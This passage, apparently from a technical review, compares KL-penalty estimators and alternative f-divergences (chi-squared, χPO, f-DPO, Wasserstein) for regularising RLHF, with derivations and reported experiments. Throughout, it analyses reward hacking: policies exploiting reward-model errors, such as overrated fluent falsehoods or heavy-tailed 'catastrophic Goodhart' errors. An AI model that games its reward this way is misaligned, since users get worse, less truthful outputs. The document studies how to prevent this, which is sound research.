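$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,d(y) = \sum_y d(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

The last sum is zero because it is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. This leaves the average of $d\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's responses. Each response's coefficient, $d$, lowers its probability when positive and raises it when negative.

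Developers can put the penalty in the reward or in the loss. If the penalty is in the reward, the code treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts β times it from the response's score, so the coefficient is the estimate. If the penalty is in the loss, the code adds β times the estimate to the training loss and differentiates through the estimate with the sampled response held fixed, so the coefficient is the derivative of the estimate with respect to $d$.

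| Estimator and place | Coefficient | $d=0.1$ | $d=2$ | $d=-2$ | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | $d$ | 0.1 | 2 | −2 | reverse KL |
| $k_1$ in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | zero |
| $k_2$ in loss | $d$ | 0.1 | 2 | −2 | reverse KL |
| $k_3$ in loss | $1-e^{-d}$ | 0.095 | 0.86 | −6.39 | forward KL |
| $k_3$ in reward | $e^{-d}-1+d$ | 0.005 | 1.14 | 4.39 | reverse KL minus forward KL |

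When $k_1$ is a term in the loss, its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which does not depend on the reference model. This gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise to training without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

For $k_3$ in the loss, the average gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

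which is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO uses this version. Its coefficient for overproduced responses never exceeds 1. Suppose a strange response keeps an advantage of 0.5 and β is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the penalty balances the advantage once $d$ reaches 5. With $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty term never exceeds 0.1, so the response's probability keeps rising.

$k_3$ in the reward is worse. At $d=-2$ the policy already produces the response too rarely, and the positive coefficient lowers its probability further.

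These formulas treat a whole response as a single choice, as Liu and colleagues do in proving that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss are equivalent. Training code usually computes the estimates token by token, which breaks the equivalence. Suppose the first token is equally likely under both models but leads to a second token with a log-ratio of 2. With $k_1$ in the reward, the penalty of 2 counts against both tokens. With a token-level $k_2$ loss, the first token has a coefficient of zero, although it caused the drift. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that token-level $k_3$ in the loss gives the forward KL for each next token, but averaged over text the policy generated.

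Where the penalty is applied also affects its strength. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, differences in reward become ten times larger while a penalty in the loss stays the same, as if β had been divided by ten. A penalty subtracted from the reward before the division keeps its size relative to the reward. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four rewards that differ by at most 0.00002 become advantages of about ±0.87. They recommend setting a minimum for the standard deviation, perhaps 0.1, particularly for reward models with continuous scores.

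### The estimators as matching losses

A short calculation, which comes from neither paper, connects two of these estimators to matching losses. Treat $d$ as the predicted score and 0 as the observed score, since the log-ratio is 0 when the policy agrees with the reference model. The identity link then gives

$$\int_0^d z\,dz = \tfrac12 d^2 = k_2,$$

and the mirror-image exponential link, $h(z) = -e^{-z}$, gives

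$$\int_0^d \left(1 - e^{-z}\right)dz = e^{-d} - 1 + d = k_3.$$

The coefficients in the loss are the link at $d$ minus the link at 0, as for any matching loss. The link for $k_3$ is steep at negative scores and nearly flat at high ones, so $k_3$ pulls strongly on dropped responses and weakly on overproduced ones. The slope of $k_1$ is 1 even when the two models agree, so $k_1$ isn't a matching loss.

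Other increasing links would also pull the log-ratio towards zero. A sigmoid link would keep the coefficient between −½ and ½. A hyperbolic sine link would pull strongly on both dropped and overproduced responses, but would produce very large gradients.

### How the estimators performed

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 mathematics problems, using GRPO with fresh samples for every update. They sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts per batch and set β to 0.5. The table gives average benchmark scores.

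| Penalty in loss | 7B, maths | 7B, general reasoning | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| $k_1$ | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| $k_2$ | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| $k_3$ | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The $k_1$ runs closely resembled those without a penalty, as the theory predicts, except that the larger model suddenly drifted further from the reference model late in training. $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference model than $k_3$ did and made training steadier, but it scored slightly lower. The paper favors $k_2$ because its gradient is correct and its training is stable. The benchmark scores don't support that choice, and they compare the estimators at a single β instead of at equal distances from the reference model.

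Shah and colleagues left out $k_2$ and compared both placements of $k_1$ and $k_3$. They first used a tiny model of binary sequences whose true gradient they could compute. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences, only $k_1$ in the reward had little bias. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

- $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse in both models at every β.
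- $k_1$ in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen at some values.
- $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss were both stable, and smaller values of β gave better results.

Using $k_1$ in the reward gave better final models than the other stable version. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, in relative terms. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the unbiased gradient. They also measured the policies' randomness and their forward KL from the reference model, but neither explained the difference in scores.

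Using an estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives the right gradient. For $k_3$, the two coefficients add up to $(e^{-d}-1+d) + (1-e^{-d}) = d$. In a test with Qwen at β = 0.1, $k_3$ in both did best on the science questions, and $k_1$ in the reward did best on mathematics. Both methods did better than $k_3$ in the loss alone.

All these experiments used problems with checkable answers. Shah and colleagues also tested models on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer code, and got the best result with no penalty. A correct-answer check is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so these tests show the harm the penalty can do but little of its benefit against reward hacking. The evidence against using $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward is more general, because both problems come from the gradient, regardless of the reward used.

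### Clipping the estimate

A few extreme log-ratios can dominate a batch, so some implementations limit them. AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for RLHF research, replaces negative estimates with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* notes that this reduces the variance but biases the estimate. In the three-response example, this raises the average from 0.26 to 0.44. When the estimate is part of the reward, clamping it at zero also removes the bonus that would help restore responses the policy has dropped.

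Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse a symmetric version that limits $d$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. They split the gap between the measured objective and the true one into errors from sampling, the reward model and clipping. For a fixed policy, rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt, the sampling error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

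$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)(1+2\beta\tau)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With β = 0.1 and four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.14 for τ = 5 and 0.35 for τ = 20. Sampling one response to each of 4,000 prompts instead, for the same total, lowers the bound for τ = 5 to 0.09. By this formula, if new prompts are easy to obtain, using them is better than sampling more responses to old ones.

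The reward-model error is at most the model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. In the three-response example, if the training responses came from the reference model, the factor would be 1.3 for the optimal policy at β = 1 and 3.2 for a policy that always produced C.

A small τ reduces the sampling error but changes the objective, and more data can't correct that. With β at 0.1 and τ at 5, the penalty for a response never exceeds 0.5. If a flawed response's reward is more than 0.5 above the reference model's average, a policy that always produces it scores higher than the reference model on the clipped objective, however unlikely the response was under the reference model. Whole-response log-ratios can average more than 25, as they did in Anthropic's 2022 training runs, so a threshold of 5 could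 remove most of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Liu and colleagues suggest another bounded penalty, which was used to train the MiniMax-01 language model. Its coefficient, $\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, can't exceed 1 in size, but it barely responds to changes in the probability of rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the coefficient is about 0.01, although the log-ratio is 4.6.

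### Samples from an older policy

PPO often makes several updates on one batch of responses, and in large training systems the sampling policy lags behind the policy being trained. When samples come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the estimators no longer average to the KL divergence. Suppose the responses in the example come from the reference model, but the current policy is the optimal one at β = 1. The average of $k_1$ over these samples is −0.24, although the KL divergence is 0.26.

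The standard correction multiplies each sample by its importance weight, $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. The weights for A, B and C are 0.43, 1.17 and 3.18, and the weighted average is again 0.26. PPO already applies this ratio to the reward, so a penalty in the reward is corrected too. Code that puts the penalty in the loss, as GRPO's does, often omits this correction. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes GRPO's gradient as a biased estimate for its intended objective.

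Without the correction, using $k_1$ in the loss is harmful. Minimising it lowers the log-probability of the sampled responses. Once the policy has begun to change, this pushes the current policy further from the one that produced those responses.

Liu and colleagues correct a penalty in the loss by first replacing it with its coefficient from the table. The code subtracts β times this coefficient from the reward, applies PPO's ratio and clipping to the result, and recalculates the coefficient for each pass through the batch. They also offer a version that clips the reward and the penalty separately. As printed, its formula takes a minimum where it should take a maximum, because the penalty is subtracted. If an overproduced response becomes more than 1+ε times as likely as when it was sampled, the penalty's gradient drops to zero when it should be pushing that probability back down.

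Another correction, which Shah and colleagues attribute to Zhang and colleagues, multiplies each token's estimate by its importance weight and differentiates the product, including the weight. For $k_3$, the weight contributes $k_3$ to the coefficient and the estimate contributes $1-e^{-d}$. These again add up to $d$, which gives the token-level reverse KL. Liu and colleagues' correction keeps the original coefficient, so $k_3$ still gives the forward KL. A developer who adds importance weights to GRPO's penalty therefore has to decide which divergence to use.

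Exact weights for whole responses are impractical because they can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight for the response is about 21,000. Implementations normally weight each token separately, which leaves some bias in the sequence-level penalty.

Even so, the penalty can help when samples are old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles, letting the sampling model lag up to 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. With β at only 0.005, training stayed stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, but became unstable with no penalty or with either of the faulty combinations. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics with a lag of up to 10 updates. Of the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward again produced the better final model.

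## Replacing KL with other f-divergences

KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh the KL penalty, even if the code estimates KL accurately. Some other f-divergences grow much faster. Of these, chi-squared divergence has the most theoretical support, and average-reward updates like Kimi's add it implicitly.

### The family and its optimal policies

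Let $u(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability ratio of a response. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of this ratio over the reference model's responses:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\big(u(y)\big), \qquad f(1) = 0.$$

Only the ratios matter. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, an f-divergence ignores how much two responses differ in meaning.

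To find the best policy, differentiate the average reward minus $\beta D_f$ with respect to the probability of one response. The result is $r(y) - \beta f'(u(y))$. At the optimum this has the same value, λ, for every response that the policy produces, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise the objective. Solving for the ratio gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

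where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $f$ is convex, $f'$ and its inverse are increasing. The optimal policy is therefore the reference probability times an increasing function of the reward, and the choice of $f$ determines the shape of that function.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f'(u)$ | Optimal ratio, with $z = (r-\lambda)/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | $\log u + 1$ | $e^{z-1}$ |
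| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $-1/u$ | $-1/z$ |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12(u-1)^2$ | $u-1$ | $\max(0,\,1+z)$ |
| Mixed chi-squared | $\tfrac12(u-1)^2 + u\log u$ | $u+\log u$ | $W(e^z)$, where $W$ solves $We^W = e^z$ |

The ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference model's grows exponentially with the reward under a reverse KL penalty, but linearly under a chi-squared penalty. With chi-squared, the ratio is zero for responses with low enough rewards, so the policy never produces them.

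In the three-response example with β at 1, λ for chi-squared is the reference model's average reward, 0.6. The ratios are 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4, which gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.56 and 0.24. Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the rare response C at 8 instead of 2.

| Penalty | A, B, C when C scores 2 | A, B, C when C scores 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.215, 0.467, 0.318 | 0.002, 0.004, 0.995 |
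| Forward KL | 0.225, 0.327, 0.448 | 0.062, 0.056, 0.882 |
| Chi-squared | 0.20, 0.56, 0.24 | 0, 0.24, 0.76 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.351, 0.472, 0.177 | 0.173, 0.270, 0.557 |

Reverse KL gives C 99.5% of the probability and chi-squared gives it 76%. If C is the best response, the mistake does no harm. But suppose C is a fluent falsehood whose true reward is −2. The average true reward is then 0.2 under the reference model, −1.99 under the KL policy, and −1.28 under the chi-squared policy. At this β, chi-squared reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. If the reward model scored C at 11 or more, the chi-squared policy would produce only C.

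The difference is much larger for very rare responses. If the reference model produces a response once in a million samples and every other response has a reward of 0, the KL-penalised policy with β at 1 produces the rare response half the time once its reward reaches 13.8. Under chi-squared, the reward would have to reach about 500,000. Chi-squared therefore protects well against strange text that the reward model overrates, but it holds back an excellent rare response just as strongly. Reverse KL and chi-squared are almost the same when the ratios of policy to reference probabilities are close to 1, so switching matters only if the policy moves far from the reference model on some responses.

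### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether a KL limit helps depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the reference model's responses have heavy-tailed scores, then for any KL budget, however small, and any target average score, however high, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

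The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average score rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)},$$

which approaches zero as $t$ grows, because with a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

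For example, let the chance of a score above $t$ be $t^{-3}$, and set $c$ to 1. When $t$ is 1,000, the policy scores above 1,000 once in a thousand responses instead of once in a billion. Its average score rises by about 1.5, and the KL is only 0.013. When $t$ is a million, the average rises by the same amount and the KL is 0.00003. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the KL would stay close to 1.

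True quality need not improve at all. If true quality has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model can't change its average by much, so nearly all of the rise in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They think it likely when developers cap the KL or adjust β to hit a target KL. The outcome is less clear with a fixed β, because the normalising constant $Z$ is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward. The objective then has no optimum, and the result depends on how training proceeds.

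Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. The paper tested Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The result on 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would raise the average score much at a low KL. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL of 13.35. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and future rewards could have heavier tails.

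Even when reward errors are light-tailed, a KL penalty can fail if the errors depend on quality. The proof that true quality keeps rising as β falls assumes that they are independent. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the reward model errs only on middling responses. Those errors can have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality, but selecting for ever higher scores still ends up selecting middling responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation.

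A simple remedy for heavy tails is to bound the reward, as SPPO does by using win rates. But if true quality has a heavy tail, a bound discards information about it. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping threshold, however large.

### What chi-squared bounds

Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response, $\bar e$ its average over the reference model's responses, and σ its standard deviation there. Since $u-1$ averages zero under the reference model, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

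$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \bar e = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(u(y)-1)\,(e(y)-\bar e) \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}.$$

The average error can't rise by more than the right-hand side, so the true reward improves by at least the rise in score minus that amount. In the example where C scores 8 but has a true reward of −2, σ is 3 and the chi-squared divergence of the optimal policy is 2.46. The bound on the rise in average error is 6.65, and the actual rise is 6.60. The average score rises by only 5.12, so the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the true reward falls.

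This bound rules out Kwa and colleagues' construction when the error has finite variance. With the $t^{-3}$ tail, the policy that had a KL of 0.013 has a chi-squared divergence of about 500, and the divergence grows with $t$. With a $t^{-1.5}$ tail, the error has a finite mean but infinite variance. The construction's chi-squared divergence then falls from 0.015 at $t = 1{,}000$ to 0.0005 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so chi-squared doesn't rule it out either.

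When chi-squared doesn't push any response to zero, the optimal ratio minus 1 is the score's deviation from its mean, divided by β. The change in average true reward is then exactly

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\hat r,\, r),$$

the covariance between score and true reward over the reference model's responses. If the two are positively correlated there, the true reward improves. In the falsehood example the covariance is −1.44, so every such β makes the policy worse than the reference model. Only a better reward model would help.

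*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a guarantee of this type for multi-step tasks. Its penalty compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there, rather than only which actions they choose in a given state. In several environments designed to provoke reward hacking, this penalty led to higher true reward than the usual one. Chi-squared was also less sensitive than KL to the penalty's strength and often led to higher true reward.

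Chi-squared is hard to use directly on whole responses from a language model. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least $\tfrac12(e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1)$, so a policy at a KL of 25 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 36 billion. A developer would need a tiny β to let the policy move that far. The gradient coefficient is $u-1$ for chi-squared, rather than the log-ratio $d$ for reverse KL, so one unusual sample could dominate a batch.

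### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, avoid that optimisation problem by changing the loss of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio with the link $\phi(u) = u + \log u$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(u(y_w)) - \beta\,\phi(u(y_l))\big]\Big).$$

The clipping limits the difference to twice the largest possible reward.

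The link is the derivative of mixed chi-squared, which adds KL to chi-squared. The KL term makes it possible to recover each reward from the policy's probabilities, as DPO's derivation requires. Chi-squared alone gives response A a probability of zero when C scores 8, and it would do the same if A's reward were −100, so the policy no longer determines that reward. The KL term, $u\log u$, keeps every probability positive because its slope goes to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero. The chi-squared term limits how large the ratios can get. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no ratio in the optimal policy exceeds 11, whereas KL alone allows ratios up to about 22,000.

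The link function also changes how far a single preference moves the policy. With a 70% win rate and β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 4,800. With the same values, χPO makes the preferred response about 7.5 times as likely as under the reference model, if the rejected response keeps its probability.

χPO does less to prevent likelihood displacement. For small ratios φ is almost the same as the logarithm. In the earlier case, with log-ratios of −3 and −12, the margin is 9.05 under χPO and 9 under DPO, so χPO tolerates the same loss of probability.

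The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi'$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall in true reward after training on $n$ pairs is at most

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the difference in βφ between any two responses. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover $\pi'$. In the three-response example, it is 1.44 for the chi-squared optimum and 10 for a policy that always produces response C, so matching the second policy takes about seven times as many pairs. DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst coverage of any candidate policy, including undesirable ones. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which DPO's error shrinks only as $1/\log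 n$ at the best β, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for χPO.

The guarantee has conditions that matter in practice. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy the developer hopes to match, and that coverage is unknown. The number of pairs required still grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The bound $V_{\max}$ must hold for every pair of responses under every candidate policy, but clipping acts only on the labelled pairs. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption some of the drift towards unlabelled responses that can cause problems in DPO.

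Huang and colleagues tested χPO on a standard summarisation dataset, with three runs per setting. The table gives average win rates, with standard errors of 0.2 to 3.9 points.

| Method | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 56.5% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| χPO, β = 0.005 | 50.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

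At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, χPO and DPO perform about equally. χPO is much more robust to long training and a small β, though it also lost 8.5 points between one and four epochs at β = 0.05. The comparison somewhat favours χPO because its penalty consists of DPO's full penalty plus another term, which makes it stronger at the same β. A DPO run with a larger β might close part of the gap. The results show that a badly chosen β does less harm with χPO, but not that χPO produces a better model when β is well tuned.

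### Earlier experiments with f-DPO

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of changing DPO's link. Its method, f-DPO, replaces β times the log-ratio with $\beta f'(u)$. This works for any $f$ whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero, because the best policy then gives every response some probability and the constant λ cancels within each pair. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence (which is symmetric in its two distributions) meet these conditions. χPO needed the extra KL term because chi-squared alone does not meet them.

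Wang and colleagues replaced KL to make outputs more varied, not to reduce reward hacking. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The divergences they tested included α-divergences, which run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. Distinct-2 measures variety as the share of distinct word pairs in the output.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
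|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL produced the most varied text but was barely more accurate than chance. Wang and colleagues present this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that developers can adjust, but the links suggest that forward KL learned less from the data. The next table shows how far one response's ratio has to move to match a 70% win rate at β = 0.1 if the other response's ratio stays at 1.

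| Link | Ratio of the preferred response | Ratio of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 4,800 | 0.0002 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 7.5 | 0.0006 |
| Jensen-Shannon | impossible | 0.0001 |
| Forward KL | impossible | 0.11 |

The derivatives of forward KL and Jensen-Shannon level off as the ratio of policy to reference probability grows. Making the preferred response more likely therefore can't produce the required margin, so training has to make the rejected response less likely instead. The gradient on the preferred response also shrinks once its probability starts to rise. These divergences are a poor choice for addressing the concern that DPO suppresses rejected responses without promoting good ones.

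Wang and colleagues also found that f-DPO reached higher rewards than PPO at a given divergence on film-review sentiment with GPT-2 Large, even though PPO trained on the true reward. Putting a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty in PPO's reward made training unstable, and moving the penalty into the loss helped. They attribute the instability to the wide range of the penalty's values. The printed formula suggests another possible cause, because it subtracts $\beta f(u)$ from the reward, while the correct coefficient is $f'(u)$. For forward KL, $-\beta f(u)$ equals $+\beta\log u$, which is a bonus for moving away from the reference model.

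The paper also proves that a small divergence limits how much training can worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For KL, the limit is $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative once the KL passes 0.125. In experiments, calibration error did grow more slowly with a larger β.

### Fixed data and repeated rounds

The χPO guarantee applies to one fixed set of comparisons, as does the sharpest result about the choice of $f$, which Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. They measure a policy by its true reward minus the penalty, and examine how much an error in the estimated reward can lower this value.

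If the second derivative of $f$ is at least α everywhere, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e(y)^2\big].$$

The shortfall is a Bregman divergence between the true and estimated rewards, and the curvature of $f$ bounds it. The right-hand side of the bound is the squared error on the reference model's responses, which least-squares fitting of the reward model reduces. The bound requires no coverage condition. For chi-squared, α is 1, and in the falsehood example with β at 1, the bound is 5 and the shortfall is 4.24.

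The second derivative for reverse KL is $1/u$, which approaches zero for large ratios, so the argument fails. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to how poorly the data cover the optimal policy. Their algorithm for KL must also subtract an uncertainty allowance from each estimated reward. Simulations and a test on images of handwritten digits agreed with both results.

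This advantage of chi-squared is limited because the shortfall is measured with the penalty included. A strong penalty keeps both the trained policy and the optimum close to the reference model, so the shortfall is small even if neither performs well. Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward, without the penalty, and their bound does depend on coverage.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) also uses fixed comparisons. It maximises one group's reward while keeping another group's reward at or above a minimum. The main analysis uses KL, and extending it to other f-divergences requires additional conditions.

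*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first general guarantees for repeated sampling. One step of its first algorithm goes as follows.

1. The current policy produces one response to a prompt and the previous policy produces another.
2. A labeller picks the better one.
3. The algorithm refits the reward model to all comparisons so far.
4. It adds a bonus to the reward of responses about which the data say little.
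5. It computes the optimal policy for the resulting rewards, with the same reference model as before.

After $T$ steps, the total shortfall from the best penalised objective grows only like $\log T$, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The bonus encourages the policy to try uncertain responses, whereas the uncertainty allowance in the offline algorithm discourages them. Trying them improves the reward model when new labels arrive at every step, but with fixed data a mistake about them would never be corrected.

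The bound holds for every $f$ that f-DPO allows, but its constant depends on the largest value of $1/(u f''(u))$. This is 1 for reverse KL and less than 1 for mixed chi-squared. For forward KL it equals the largest probability ratio, so the guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the reference model. Pure chi-squared falls outside the theorem for the same reason it doesn't fit DPO. Mixed chi-squared satisfies the conditions on $f$ in both the offline and the online analysis, so it has the strongest theoretical support of the alternatives to KL.

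The bonus takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues propose a second algorithm that samples responses whose probabilities would change most if the estimated reward changed slightly. After many steps, its shortfall is roughly proportional to $1/T$. In simulations with ten possible actions and linear rewards, this algorithm did better than the first. Mixed chi-squared had smaller shortfalls than KL, but this difference is hard to interpret because each divergence defines its own objective. Sampling from the policy that was optimal for the estimated reward, with no bonus, was also competitive, which is encouraging for ordinary iterated RLHF because it does much the same.

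The online theorem describes a different process from the loop that developers run. It assumes that each step adds one comparison and computes the optimal policy exactly, and that the true reward is among a finite set of candidates. Each round in Wolf and colleagues' experiment instead used a large batch of labels and many approximate PPO steps. The theorem also assumes a fixed reference model, so it gives no guarantee for training that replaces the reference between rounds.

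## Penalties based on token meaning and on preference shares

Two criticisms of KL apply to every other f-divergence. These penalties don't distinguish switching to a synonym from switching to an unrelated word. They also don't make the policy give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. When 60% of people prefer one answer, the policy may give it 15% of the time, or 99%. Researchers have proposed a separate penalty to address each problem.

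### A distance between tokens

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a distance that depends on which tokens gain and lose probability. The method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), assigns every pair of tokens a cost $C_{ij}$ equal to the distance between their embeddings in the SFT model.

Think of the reference model's next-token probabilities as piles of sand. A transport plan $P$ turns them into the policy's probabilities by moving an amount $P_{ij}$ from token $j$ to token $i$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

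$$D_W(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \pi(i), \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(j).$$

Suppose a model has to name the animal in a picture of a small cat. Let the distance between "cat" and "kitten" be 0.2 and the distance from either word to "table" be 1.

| | cat | kitten | table | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
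| Policy that prefers "kitten" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| Policy that prefers "table" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.46 | 0.70 |

KL is the same for both policies because "kitten" and "table" started with the same probability. The Wasserstein distance is five times as large for the policy that puts more probability on "table".

The result depends on how well the embeddings capture meaning. Embeddings reflect how people use words, so opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can lie close together, and the penalty for swapping them would be small. The penalty for a given swap is also the same in every context.

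### How the distance enters the reward

Finding the optimal transport plan exactly is too slow for a large vocabulary. WPR therefore subtracts $\tfrac1\lambda$ times the plan's entropy from the transport cost, which favours plans that spread probability over more token pairs. The best plan then has the form $P_{ij} = u_i\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,v_j$. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds the factors $u_i$ and $v_j$ by alternately rescaling the rows to match the policy's probabilities and the columns to match the reference model's. A larger λ brings the result closer to the true Wasserstein distance, and Na and colleagues use λ = 100.

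The penalty for producing token $i$ is $\beta\phi_i$, where $\phi_i = \tfrac1\lambda\log u_i$. Here $\phi_i$ measures how much the distance would grow if the policy gave that token slightly more probability. In the example, $\phi$ is about 0.22 higher for "kitten" than for "cat" under the policy that prefers "kitten", and about 1.02 higher for "table" than for "cat" under the policy that prefers "table". PPO can use these penalties in place of the usual log-ratios. The paper prints the formula for $\phi$ with a minus sign, which contradicts its proof and would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

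The proof also treats the remaining terms of the distance formula as constant. This is valid when choosing the current token, but these terms vary with the preceding text, so the penalty doesn't fully account for how an early token affects distances later in the response.

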